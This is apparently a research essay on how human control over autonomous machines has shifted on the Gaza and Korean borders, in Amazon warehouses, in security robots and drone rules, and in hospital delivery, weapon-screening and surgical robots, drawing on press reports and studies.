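Israel sent soldiers back to the Gaza border after the attack. Four battalions, a few thousand soldiers, had guarded it that morning. Mosaic's *The Israeli Army Is Fundamentally Changing How It Defends Israel* (2024) reported plans to at least double that number and build a line of outposts along the fence and beside nearby communities. Stars and Stripes (2025) described a policy that relied more on soldiers, tanks, drones and jets at the borders. In mid-2026, an officer told The Jerusalem Post that soldiers rather than residents were now "at the edge".

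The army also kept its remote surveillance but planned to make it harder to disable. Troops would be able to control the same systems from several places, according to a summary in Daily Alert, so losing one control room would no longer cut off surveillance along a whole stretch of border. The plans also included a one-kilometre buffer zone inside Gaza and attack drones that soldiers on the border could use before the air force arrived.

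The change put people back to work watching and responding. The army had never publicly given up having a person decide when to fire, so that was not part of the change.

It also required many soldiers. The army warned that combat troops, who had gone home every two weeks for 15 years, would now go home about every two and a half weeks at best, according to Ynetnews' *IDF warns of soldier shortage and extreme burden on troops*. The army needed thousands more soldiers for new outposts on the Lebanese front alone.

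Israel has since reversed part of the increase near Gaza. JNS's *Concern at reduced IDF presence near Gaza Strip* reported that the government planned to cut the number of reservists on duty in 2026 from 60,000 to 40,000, leaving some communities with three reserve soldiers each and too few people to guard their gates. Residents interviewed for Ynetnews' *Fewer IDF guards, open gates* feared a repeat of the attack. A retired general who had returned to duty after the attack told JNS that the risk was reasonable because Hamas was weaker and Israeli forces were now deployed inside Gaza. If he is right, many of the soldiers had moved forward rather than left. But the cut also shows that the cost of soldiers can soon become a reason to remove them again, even after a disaster.

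### Fewer soldiers on the Korean border

South Korea plans to move in the opposite direction. In April 2026 its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced that AI surveillance would allow the army to cut the troops at its frontline outposts from about 22,000 to 6,000. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives 2040 as the target date. The main reason is a shortage of young people. The armed forces shrank from about 560,000 active-duty troops in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and Ahn expects the number of conscripts to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to about 160,000 in the coming years.

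*Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the army will reorganise its general outpost (GOP) security in two stages. At present, frontline brigades take turns guarding the border. On 1 October 2027, the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions will each get a unit dedicated to the job, which will free combat units to train. The army will assess how these units perform before it creates larger security brigades. This is a transition rather than drift, since officials have announced the change, explained it and scheduled a review.

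Cutting the number of soldiers on the border from 22,000 to 6,000 would leave far fewer people to respond to an alert. Spread evenly over the 250-kilometre border, the force would fall from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so 24 soldiers could keep only about five on duty at any moment, even if all of them did guard duty. The plan therefore depends on mobile units that can reach an intruder quickly. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* describes these units as part of the reform.

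It also depends on computers that the ministry may not have. The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reported that the military estimated it needed about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and had around 500. The military had already dropped a plan to buy 320 more because it lacked suitable space for them. Security rules prevent it from using commercial cloud services, and new protected data centres would cost more than 2 trillion won (about $1.4 billion).

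These figures give more reason to doubt a quick start than the 2040 target. The estimate of 50,000 appears to cover the military's use of AI in general, and 14 years is long enough to build data centres. Some border software may not need data centres, since a camera can recognise people on site, as one of the new American towers does.

Reports describe AI watching the border and soldiers responding, so the plan does not appear to change who decides to fire. The army is cautious about robots even for dangerous scouting in the DMZ. Its chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, wants to send in robots and drones after a mine injured three soldiers in September 2026. But he warned that a robot or drone could stray across the line between the two Koreas and trigger an incident (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*).

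The shortage of troops could still create pressure for automatic firing later. If every remote gun needed an operator and a commander around the clock, as the SGR-A1 reportedly did, each gun would take about ten soldiers to staff. A hundred guns would need 1,000 of the remaining 6,000 soldiers. The army could save soldiers by giving each operator more guns, which would leave less time for each decision, or by letting the guns fire unless someone stopped them.

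The Gaza fence points to a risk in this plan even if people keep control of every shot. Ahn cites cheap drones that can defeat expensive weapons as a reason to modernise, but such drones could also attack the cameras and communications meant to replace his soldiers.

### Could automatic guns prevent a war?

Velez-Green, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that automatic guns on the Korean border could make war less likely. He reasoned that leaders often start wars because they expect to win and gain from it, and that a stronger defence lowers those expectations. Human sentries get tired, distracted and frightened, and a gun that needs approval to fire is only as fast as its operator. A gun that fires automatically under human supervision would be harder to overwhelm, so North Korea would have less reason to attack. Speed matters because Seoul is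 only 35 miles from the border and its defenders must hold the line until reinforcements arrive.

The need for speed depends on the kind of attack. The SGR-A1 can spot a person up to a mile away at night. From that distance, someone walking at five kilometres an hour would take about ten minutes to come within range of its gun, so an operator would have plenty of time to look at the picture, talk to the person and decide. If thirty soldiers charged at three metres a second and the operator needed ten seconds to approve each target, approving all thirty would take five minutes. The attackers could run 900 metres in that time, which is more than the gun's range. Velez-Green's argument is much stronger for an invasion, or for a sniper who fires and hides, than for the lone intruders a sentry usually meets.

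During an invasion, a commander could authorise automatic fire across one sector for ten minutes, after which the guns would again require approval for each shot. This would keep most of the deterrent effect of leaving the guns on automatic all year, while limiting the danger in peacetime. Everyone would need to know which mode the guns were in, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq did not know which mode their missile systems were in.

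Opponents fear that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to fight. Velez-Green accepts this for some weapons but thinks it does not apply to a fixed, short-range gun, which cannot seize territory. This is a good reply about deliberate attacks, but it does not cover accidental war. An automatic gun could cause the kind of clash it was meant to prevent if it shot a North Korean soldier who was lost or trying to defect.

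The guns also cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, as Boulanin and Verbruggen point out. Velez-Green would therefore use them only where there are no civilians. He argues that this rules out the US–Mexico border but not the DMZ, which is heavily fortified and which most North Korean refugees avoid by escaping through China. A few refugees still cross the DMZ directly. The SGR-A1 can recognise raised hands, which might save some of them if they knew to raise their hands and the camera could see them.

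If a gun fired at the wrong person, a nearby operator could send a stop signal or switch the gun off at the machine. Velez-Green admits that this would probably come too late for the first victims. Lin and colleagues mention a South African robotic cannon that malfunctioned in 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14, which shows how much harm a gun can do before anyone stops it. An enemy who cut communications, as Hamas did, could also block the stop signal, and someone would then have to approach the gun while it was firing to switch it off.

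Human Rights Watch wants a ban on such weapons before they spread, partly for reasons that do not depend on how well the weapons work. It argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and that killing by algorithm reduces people to data points (Human Rights Watch, 2025). This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate gun. If the guns prevented a war, someone who judges weapons only by how many people die could reject the objection, but someone who thinks that every person has a right to have a human decide whether to kill them could not.

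The deterrence argument also has a difficulty, because a weapon deters only an enemy who knows about it or at least suspects it. Velez-Green writes that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode even if the SGR-A1 had one, because of the bad publicity. North Korea might have feared the gun anyway, but an official denial weakens the threat. The Gaza guns were publicly known, and Hamas responded by planning how to destroy them.

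## How has human control changed in warehouses?

Most warehouse robots never needed a person to approve each movement. The robots Amazon acquired when it bought the manufacturer Kiva Systems in 2012 already drove themselves, and Amazon used fences to keep them away from people. Since then, human control has changed mainly in situations where people and robots interact, such as when someone walks into the robots' area or a robot fails to pick up an item. Warehouses and other commercial sites also use patrol robots and drones as guards, and the question of human approval for these machines is closer to the one at the border.

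### From fences to vests

Amazon's drive units, the successors of Kiva's robots, slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out the items. Amazon says its older kinds of mobile robot usually work inside a fence and follow stickers on the floor along paths that a central controller chooses.

People still have to enter the robots' area when a toy falls off a shelf or robots block each other. An Amazon Robotics executive told TechCrunch that workers used to mark the squares of floor where they planned to work so that the traffic software would send robots around them. Amazon then gave them a wearable device that robots detect from further away, which made the marking unnecessary. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) describes a worker in Connecticut whose belt made the nearest robots halt and the others slow down or change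 route. She found it "a little nerve-racking at first" to hear robots she could not see.

The table compares these arrangements with Proteus, a newer Amazon robot that works outside the fence.

| Arrangement | What a worker does before entering | What keeps robots away |
|---|---|---|
| Marked squares | Marks the area where she will work | Traffic software routes robots around it |
| Belt or vest | Puts it on and activates it | Robots receive its signal, then stop, slow down or change route |
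| Proteus | Nothing | The robot's own sensors detect her |

With the marked squares and the vest, a worker has to act before she is fully protected. If she forgets, she has only the fence and the robots' ordinary obstacle detection. Around Proteus, her protection no longer depends on her remembering, but she also no longer decides when a robot may come near her.

### Proteus leaves the fence

Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon announced Proteus in June 2022 as its first fully autonomous mobile robot, which would not be confined to caged-off areas. Proteus carries wheeled carts of packages to the loading docks. It chooses its own path on a digital map, but a warehouse management system still selects which cart it moves.

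Amazon reached this point slowly. IEEE Spectrum's *What’s Going on With Amazon’s “High-Tech” Warehouse Robots?* describes an earlier test robot that moved slowly and had human chaperones when other manufacturers were well past that stage. The chaperones and the public launch suggest that Amazon planned the transition rather than drifting into it.

The transition is also small so far. All the fleet figures come from Amazon. The company had about 15,000 drive units in 2014 and more than 200,000 in 2019, and in mid-2025 it announced its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. But in June 2026 it had Proteus at only 25 sites, at most about 8% of the network, all in the United States and only in dock areas. Fenced machines also remain in use. Amazon planned to keep using both fenced and unfenced robots, according to Wessling in *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus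 AMR*. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, found Hercules drive units at work in Kent, Washington.

Amazon is testing a new version of Proteus that could work anywhere on a site and take instructions in ordinary language. "It figures out the priority, the route, the timing," an Amazon vice president said, according to Davey's report for Reuters. Letting a robot choose the order of its tasks reduces human control more than letting it choose a path, because a supervisor who gives one general instruction may not know which job the robot will do next. In June this version was still in Amazon's laboratories, and the company planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Such plans can change quickly. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update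 to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*.

### What does the fence's job now?

A robot that shares the floor needs to detect people and stop in time. The usual device is a safety-rated laser scanner, which checks itself for faults and stops the robot if it finds one. The scanner watches two areas around the robot. When something enters the outer area, the robot slows down, and when something enters the inner one, it stops. The inner area has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance:

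*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)*

Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, but only 12 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. Operators therefore set speed limits by zone, with lower limits in narrow aisles and at blind corners than in open areas.

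A supervisor could not do this job because the robot, at walking pace, covers those 1.2 metres in less than a second, which is too fast for anyone to look at a screen and veto the movement. People are therefore out of the loop for the last metre, which is safer than asking for their approval. They are on the loop for slower problems, such as a robot dragging a broken cart. Anyone nearby can press an emergency stop button, and someone then has to reset the robot before it moves again.

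Sharing the floor with people also slows robots down. Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot* notes that robots of this kind move more slowly than people and stop whenever they detect an obstacle. An owner who wants faster deliveries therefore has a reason to raise the speed limits or shrink the detection areas. Either change would reduce the safety margin without changing the robot's mode.

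People still maintain the conditions that the sensors need. At Amazon, "floor monitors" clear away spills and stray objects, and technicians clean each Proteus robot's cameras and sensors as part of a 13-week maintenance routine. If an owner cut these jobs to save money, the robot might detect less with the same sensors. Rasmussen's theory predicts this kind of erosion.

### What the standards mean by a mode

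Three industrial standards cover most of these machines. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including robots that carry loads. ANSI/A3 R15.08 is an American standard for industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for manufacturers and installers. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers robotic arms.

| Standard | Main operating modes | Control over switching |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Automatic, manual and maintenance | Restricted to authorised people |
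| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Automatic and manual | Restricted to authorised people |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Automatic and manual | A secured selector, such as a key switch or access code |

In automatic mode the machine carries out its task by itself with its safeguards active, while in manual mode a person directly controls its movement. A technician who needs to stand beside a robot arm usually puts it into a manual mode limited to 0.25 metres a second and holds an enabling switch. The arm stops if the technician releases the switch or grips it too hard, so it can move only with the technician's continuous permission.

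These modes determine who moves the machine and which safeguards apply, but not whether a person must approve its next action (in the loop) or can only monitor and object (on the loop). Suppose an arm sends a supervisor a picture and waits for approval before each difficult pick. If a software update lets it proceed unless he objects, it moves from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it remains in automatic mode.

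The standards limit switching to authorised people, but the employer decides who they are, so the restriction has little effect if every shift leader knows the code. The standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, although manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation.

### When a robot can't pick an item

Robots that handle individual items fail more often than robots that carry shelves, so their owners depend on exception handling. Some companies provide it remotely, usually in the following steps:

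1. The arm's camera photographs a bin, and software rates the possible ways of gripping the next item.
2. If no option scores above a set threshold, the software sends the picture to a remote worker.
3. The worker marks a place to grip or tells the arm to skip the item.
4. The software checks that the movement is safe, and the arm tries it.
5. If that fails too, someone on site takes over.

The remote worker is in the loop only for the items the software refers to her, and she does not see the rest. The threshold determines how many she sees. If an engineer lowers it, she will get fewer requests and more goods will probably be dropped or damaged, again without a change in the operating mode.

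Amazon has disclosed how often its Vulcan robotic arm needs help from people, who work on site rather than remotely. Vulcan takes items from the highest and lowest shelves, so that workers don't have to climb ladders or crouch. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives deployment records from January to March 2025. The software could not plan a pick for about 19.4% of requests and passed them to people. Vulcan attempted 5,157 picks and completed 4,690, or 90.9%. If all the remaining requests led to attempts, Vulcan completed about 73% of all requests. Each failure can send a whole set of shelves on an extra trip to a human picker.

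The request rate largely determines how many arms one remote worker can help. Suppose each arm handles an item every ten seconds and each request takes ten seconds to resolve. If the arms refer 2% of items, the fan-out formula gives about 51 arms per person, or 35 if the worker is busy at most 70% of the time. At Vulcan's rate of 19.4%, the formula gives six. A supplier's promise of fifty robots per person is therefore hard to judge unless the supplier also publishes its request rate and the time each request takes.

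Silicon Canals repeats a report that only about 100 of the 2,500 employees at one heavily automated warehouse oversee robots. These figures do not show how many robots each of those workers supervises or how often the robots fail.

Some robot failures do not require human help. *Stow* (2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to pack items into fabric shelves. Sometimes the robot failed to insert an item but kept hold of it and could try again later. At other times an item fell on the floor. Item tracking recorded both outcomes automatically, and human observers then checked every result. The observers also noted less obvious problems, such as an item sticking out of its bin, that could cause trouble once the shelves moved. A remote worker who saw only the failures that the software recognised might miss these problems.

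The need for human help can also fall as software improves. Amazon's Robin arms pick packages out of piles, and *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts from past picks which grip is most likely to work. According to Huxiu, the model raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut failures by almost a fifth. With fewer failures, a company can assign more arms to each worker.

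### Fewer serious injuries, more minor ones

The best evidence on safety compares Amazon warehouses with and without robots. An April 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* found 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic sites but 77% more minor ones, which it linked to repetitive movement, according to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. In Reddit posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as easier on the body but more mentally draining, because it was faster and more repetitive.

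Other studies look less favourable to robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, analysed the injury data Amazon reported to the US government for 2017 to 2020 and found higher rates at sites with robots. O'Brien describes an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which reached a similar conclusion from records of 28 warehouses. At one in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. Amazon replied that comparisons with other companies were misleading because it records even small injuries.

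Some of these findings are compatible. Suppose a warehouse has two severe and four minor injuries a year for every 100 workers. If severe injuries fell by 40% and minor ones rose by 77%, the total would increase from 6 to about 8.3. Robots would then look harmful in a study of all injuries but helpful in a study of severe ones. This pattern cannot explain Tracy, where serious injuries rose, but one site is weak evidence about other warehouses.

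These comparisons cannot show whether removing the fence is safe. The union coalition's data end before Amazon launched Proteus. The figures combine injuries from collisions, lifting and repetitive work, and most of the proposed explanations concern the pace of work rather than collisions. Amazon may also have put robots in its busiest warehouses, where injuries would have been more common anyway. A letter to Amazon's chief executive, published by the Senate HELP Committee, attributes injuries to working conditions, including the required pace, but does not single out robots. A proper test would compare collisions and near misses in the same dock areas before and after Proteus arrived.

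Control also includes who sets the pace of work. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, notes in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) that older automation usually kept machines away from workers, whereas Amazon's robots work near people and can "dictate the pace of work". Fortune (2025) reported that the robots saved workers miles of walking but sometimes raised their targets. Safety standards protect workers' power to stop a machine far better than their power to slow it down. A picker may have an emergency stop within reach but no say in how fast the shelves arrive.

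### Guards in a distant control room

Security robots keep a person involved for a different reason. They deal with people who may not want to be found. Knightscope makes wheeled robots that patrol places such as car parks and send video and alerts to monitoring staff. Cobalt designed an indoor robot to work with a remote guard, who could speak to people through it. Asylon runs docked drones and four-legged robots from a remote operations centre.

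These machines mostly patrol without case-by-case approval. Someone sets the route and schedule in advance, and software looks for things such as a person in a closed area or an open door. The remote guard decides how to respond to an alert, for example by dismissing it, talking to the person, sending a local guard or calling the police. The guard is therefore on the loop for the patrol and in the loop for most actions that affect people, like the agent who answers a border tower's alert.

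The main weakness is the same, since nobody can respond to an intruder the software fails to report. A remote guard may also never have visited the building. A guard on site might recognise the cleaner who always comes in at five, but a remote guard watching forty buildings probably would not.

### From one pilot per drone to several

Guard drones, unlike ground robots, are subject to Part 107 of the US aviation rules, which has covered small commercial drones since 2016. Part 107 bars one person from piloting more than one drone at a time and requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive either requirement if a company shows that the flight would be safe. Drone light shows, in which one pilot controls a whole fleet, were an early use of these waivers.

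The one-pilot rule limits how many drones can be in the air at once, so one pilot can still cover several depots while their drones are docked. Suppose a pilot in an operations centre covers five depots and has waivers to fly beyond her line of sight. If each depot needs six 15-minute flights during a ten-hour night, she will be flying for seven and a half hours, so one pilot is enough as long as no two flights overlap. But if alarms go off at two depots at the same time, the second drone has to wait. With a waiver to fly several drones at once, she can launch both immediately, but she has to divide her attention between them and may respond late if one gets into trouble.

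The FAA wants to replace much of this case-by-case process with Part 108, a rule for routine flights beyond the line of sight. Under the version it proposed in August 2025, companies would hold a permit or certificate for their operations. The aircraft would largely fly themselves, and a "flight coordinator" would oversee them and intervene when necessary, without needing a pilot's licence. Human-on-the-loop control, with one person supervising several drones, would become a normal way of working that companies no longer have to justify as an exception.

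The FAA's Part 108 rule was not final on 3 December 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, and the White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the final text since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Companies still need waivers until a final rule takes effect, and the final terms may differ from the proposal.

Much of the dispute is about collisions rather than the number of drones per person. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on that part in January, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other. These gaps also matter for supervision, because a coordinator with ten drones may have only seconds to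 notice a small plane without a transmitter in front of one of them. The drone would therefore have to detect and avoid the plane by itself.

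## How has human control changed in hospitals?

Hospital robots work among people who are ill, in a hurry or under anaesthetic and may be unable to move out of the way. Hospitals have given machines the most freedom in corridors and the least in operating theatres. The table compares the machines by which actions a person still approves.

| Machine | What it does by itself | What a person still approves |
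|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Drives, passes through doors and takes lifts | The order and the handover |
| Patrol robot | Drives a set route and films | Any response to what it films |
| Weapon scanner | Picks out visitors who may be armed | The search, and whether the visitor may stay |
| Most surgical robots | Nothing | Everything, since the surgeon directs each movement |
| Bone-cutting robot | Proposes a plan and cuts the bone | The plan |

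### One delivery, step by step

TUG, a robot made by Aethon, hauls carts of meals, linen, medicines and waste. Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics, has one arm and lockable drawers for items such as medicines and laboratory samples. Either robot could bring a medicine from the basement pharmacy to a nurse on the sixth floor.

1. The nurse places an order. With Moxi she can use a kiosk at the nursing station or send a text message, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital robots bolstering nurses energy, time*.
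2. A pharmacy worker puts the medicine in a drawer and locks it. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, patients and visitors cannot open Moxi's drawers.
3. The robot drives to the lift, using its sensors to steer around people and objects.
4. It rides to the sixth floor. TUG communicates with the lift through equipment that Aethon supplies, as Aethon's *It’s more than a delivery robot* explains, while Moxi presses the buttons with its arm.
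5. It stops short of the bedside, and a member of staff takes the medicine to the patient.

Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said in IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals* (2020) that the company planned from the start to keep its Moxi robot out of patients' rooms. The TUG robots that carry meals at a Scripps hospital in California stop even earlier, in the lift lobby, and staff carry the trays from there.

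People are therefore in the loop at the start and end of the trip, and at most on the loop in between. Scripps staff follow the robots on iPads, and Aethon's command centre monitors its customers' robots around the clock. But the centre's technicians mainly respond when software detects a problem. This is exception handling, as with the warehouse arms that send difficult picks to a remote worker.

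A person may not always need to place the order either. Thomaz said software could infer from a patient's electronic record that a ward needed something and send the robot without a request from staff. She considered this one of the more powerful ideas from the company's trials. It would save nurses some work, but the first person who could question a mistaken order would be whoever loaded the drawer.

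### Help that nobody counts

Aethon's technicians resolve over 97% of alerts from the company's robots without involving the hospital, an Aethon vice president says in Yardi's *Medical Robots*, an undated article on a software company's website. For the rest, they ask a hospital employee to move the robot or the bed in front of it.

This figure comes from the company and is apparently old. It is a share of alerts, so it doesn't show how often the robots need help. An Indiana hospital that has used TUGs since 2012 recorded 41,510 deliveries in 2023, or about 114 a day, according to Parkview Health's *Newest fleet of robots continue supporting safety and efficiency* (2024). By Aethon's figure, staff there would have had to free a robot about once every three days if one delivery in ten raised an alert, or three or four times a day if every delivery did. Neither estimate counts the times a nurse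 pushes a chair aside before the robot raises an alert.

In *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021) studied how staff and robots worked together in the basement of a Danish hospital. The hospital had installed the robots in 2016 to tow heavy carts of cutlery for its kitchen staff. The researchers interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen, and watched two robots at work. The hospital had marked lanes for the robots at the junctions, but the robots kept leaving these lanes to avoid trucks, cyclists and boxes. A robot that could not get past a box waited, and could run out of power before anyone moved the box.

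Eight of the 16 kitchen workers did the robots' jobs themselves because they could not rely on them. A tablet showed them where each robot was but not what it was doing, so they could monitor the robots but did not know when to intervene. Porters, who got stuck behind the slow machines and gained nothing from them, sometimes switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup conclude that the kitchen staff had become caretakers of machines meant to relieve them. A pilot might have exposed these problems earlier, but the hospital had not run one. The study of one basement is little evidence of how common these problems are, but it shows that a hospital with working robots can still depend on people to do the robots' jobs.

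Such help can cancel out the time a robot saves. Suppose it takes a nurse six minutes to fetch an item and one minute to meet the robot. If someone has to spend ten minutes freeing the robot on one trip in ten, each delivery takes an average of two minutes of staff time, which is four minutes less than fetching the item. If half the trips need a rescue, the robot saves no time. The delivery log could look the same in both cases, since the item arrives either way.

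Some companies disclose that people help operate their robots. *Hospitals are leaning on an AI-powered therapy robot* (Golden, 2025) reports that Robin, a therapy robot that talks and plays with patients in 30 American health care facilities, is about 30% autonomous and that remote operators control the rest. The 30% could refer to time, speech or movement, so it is hard to compare with figures for other robots. The company's chief executive, Karen Khachikyan, says that data from each interaction brings Robin closer to working independently, which would reduce the need for remote operators.

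### Two hospitals give up Moxi

A shortage of nurses makes delivery robots attractive. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, introduced the delivery robot Moxi in 2023. One of its hospitals, Good Samaritan, had already left beds empty because it lacked staff, a nurse said in Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* At the peak of the pilot, 14 robots worked in five hospitals.

Nurses told Proof News that the robots got lost and stalled in front of lifts. At Good Samaritan, a human handler eventually had to accompany Moxi. Nurses there stopped trusting it with blood samples, because a late sample would be useless and they would have to draw another from a critically ill patient. At Tacoma General, a robot followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner until it got out at its floor.

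Good Samaritan stopped using the robots in July 2024, and Tacoma General stopped in August 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that MultiCare said the robots' cost did not match their use. The work went back to people and to the pneumatic tubes that already carried small items between floors. The hospitals returned to human control because the robots saved too little work, and apparently not because they wanted people to make more of the decisions.

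Thomaz replied that Diligent had kept engineers on site and that the early deployments had helped it improve how Moxi uses lifts. MultiCare's experience may also be unusual. Of 14 other hospitals that Proof News contacted, five confirmed that they still used Moxi and the rest did not answer. Diligent says that its nearly 100 robots have completed over 1.3 million tasks, but that total does not show how many tasks needed a handler.

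Hospitals are still adopting such machines. Hawaiʻi Pacific Health's *New Delivery Robot Debuts in Hawaiʻi at Straub Benioff Medical Center* (2025) describes a robot, introduced in Honolulu in May 2025, that carries medicines from the pharmacy to nursing stations. In August 2026 Diligent Robotics began sending out Moxi 2.0, whose first sites include Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The company told The Robot Report that the first version often had to move conservatively, while the new one can move "with more confidence without compromising safety". It also promises faster deliveries and longer working hours. A robot that moves less cautiously could need fewer rescues, or it could leave people less room. Hospitals would need to count both rescues and collisions to find out.

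Robots are also a disputed answer to the shortage. Moxi arrived at Good Samaritan while nurses were asking in contract talks for colleagues to cover their breaks. Laurel Riek, who designs hospital robots at the University of California, San Diego, told Proof News that hospitals should first give nurses less work, fair pay and enough colleagues. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, pointed out that a nurse on an errand may hear a patient gasping or notice a dangerous reading on a monitor. Sending a robot saves the nurse the walk, but the hospital loses that chance to catch an emergency, and a delivery log would not record the loss.

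### A weak point in remote supervision

Remote supervision works only if the connection to the robots is secure. In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws, known together as JekyllBot:5, in the TUG Home Base Server. Hospitals use this server to control and communicate with their TUG robots, according to *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department (HHS).

*JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals* (Paganini, 2022) reports a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that an attacker could have disabled the system, taken full control of the robots' functions or obtained sensitive information. Cynerio said an attack would have needed little skill and could have opened the robots' live camera feeds, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots*. Aethon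 has since fixed the flaws.

None of these reports describes an actual attack, only what an attacker could have done. Cynerio sells security to hospitals, so it gains from alarming findings, but CISA's warning and Aethon's repairs support the main point. A server that lets a few people supervise a whole fleet can also let one intruder control it. If the supervisors' pictures and stop commands pass through the same server, they could lose both when they need them, as the operators of the Gaza fence did. If the robot had a stop control that worked without the network, someone in the corridor could at least intervene.

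### Guards who answer the scanner

Violence against staff pushes hospitals to automate security. The rate of violence against American health workers rose by 63% between 2011 and 2018, according to WHYY's *Penn Medicine invests $28M in new weapons detection, security tools*. Penn Medicine, a hospital group in Philadelphia, responded with a programme that includes AI weapon scanners made by Evolv.

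Visitors walk between two panels that detect metal. If the software flags an object as weapon-shaped, the scanner beeps, and a tablet shows a picture of the visitor with a red box around the place to check. A guard then searches the visitor and decides what to do. Anyone carrying a weapon must leave, even if they have a licence for it.

In its first three months, the scanner in one hospital's main lobby led guards to 123 guns, 72 knives and 143 other weapons. About 2,500 people pass through the lobby each day, so guards found roughly one weapon for every 680 people. Most alerts are for harmless objects such as umbrellas and glasses cases. The guard is in the loop for searching people and turning them away. But like an agent who relies on a border tower, the guard gets no alert for what the software misses.

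These counts cannot show how many weapons the scanner missed. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The BBC reported that Evolv agreed to a proposed settlement that would ban unsupported claims, but did not admit wrongdoing.

Making a scanner more sensitive can overwhelm guards. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* describes a school where an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife in 2022 that was later used in a stabbing. Officials then raised the sensitivity, which produced a 50% false positive rate. If half of the harmless visitors to Penn's lobby set off the scanner, guards would have to handle about 1,250 false alerts a day, or one every 35 seconds over twelve hours.

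Many hospitals use such scanners or simpler metal detectors. Six in ten hospitals in a 2024 survey used weapon detectors in their emergency departments, according to Campus Safety's *Weapons Detection System Finds Over 3,100 Threats at Hospital*. *Effectiveness of Environmental Design Interventions to Reduce Aggression and Violence*, a 2025 review, found that opinions on weapon screening differ, and that participants in one study feared that metal detectors could create a false sense of security. Most violent incidents in hospitals involve no weapon, so staff would still have to deal with most of the violence even if scanners detected every weapon.

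Patrol robots have less power over visitors. Houston Methodist Hospital has used two Knightscope robots since 2018 to patrol public hallways on set routes and look for people in closed areas. Security officers review the video live or later, according to Popular Science's *This egg-shaped security robot is now roaming hospitals*. Officers need to be watching live to respond to an intruder, because they can only investigate if they see the recording afterward. The robots are unarmed, move at no more than three miles an hour and have a button that connects anyone in trouble to a live officer, according to Houston Methodist.

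The evidence that security robots prevent crime is thin. Stacy Stephens, a co-founder of Knightscope, told Popular Science that incidents at a Californian health care provider fell from two a week to none within a year of the robots' arrival. He did not name the provider or a similar site without robots for comparison. Knightscope announced in February 2025 that another hospital had put a robot in its parking areas. But across all kinds of sites, at least 13 of 21 known security robot programmes have ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. Stephens thinks robots could replace guards entirely in many places, though probably not in health care.

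### What the surgeon still controls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared its first surgical robot in 1993. It held a camera, which the surgeon turned with foot pedals. Surgeons still control most surgical robots directly. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 database records, found 49 robots with FDA clearances between 2015 and 2023, and sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy.

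| Level | What the robot does | Number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a particular task | 4 (8%) |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and can carry it out under supervision | 3 (6%) |
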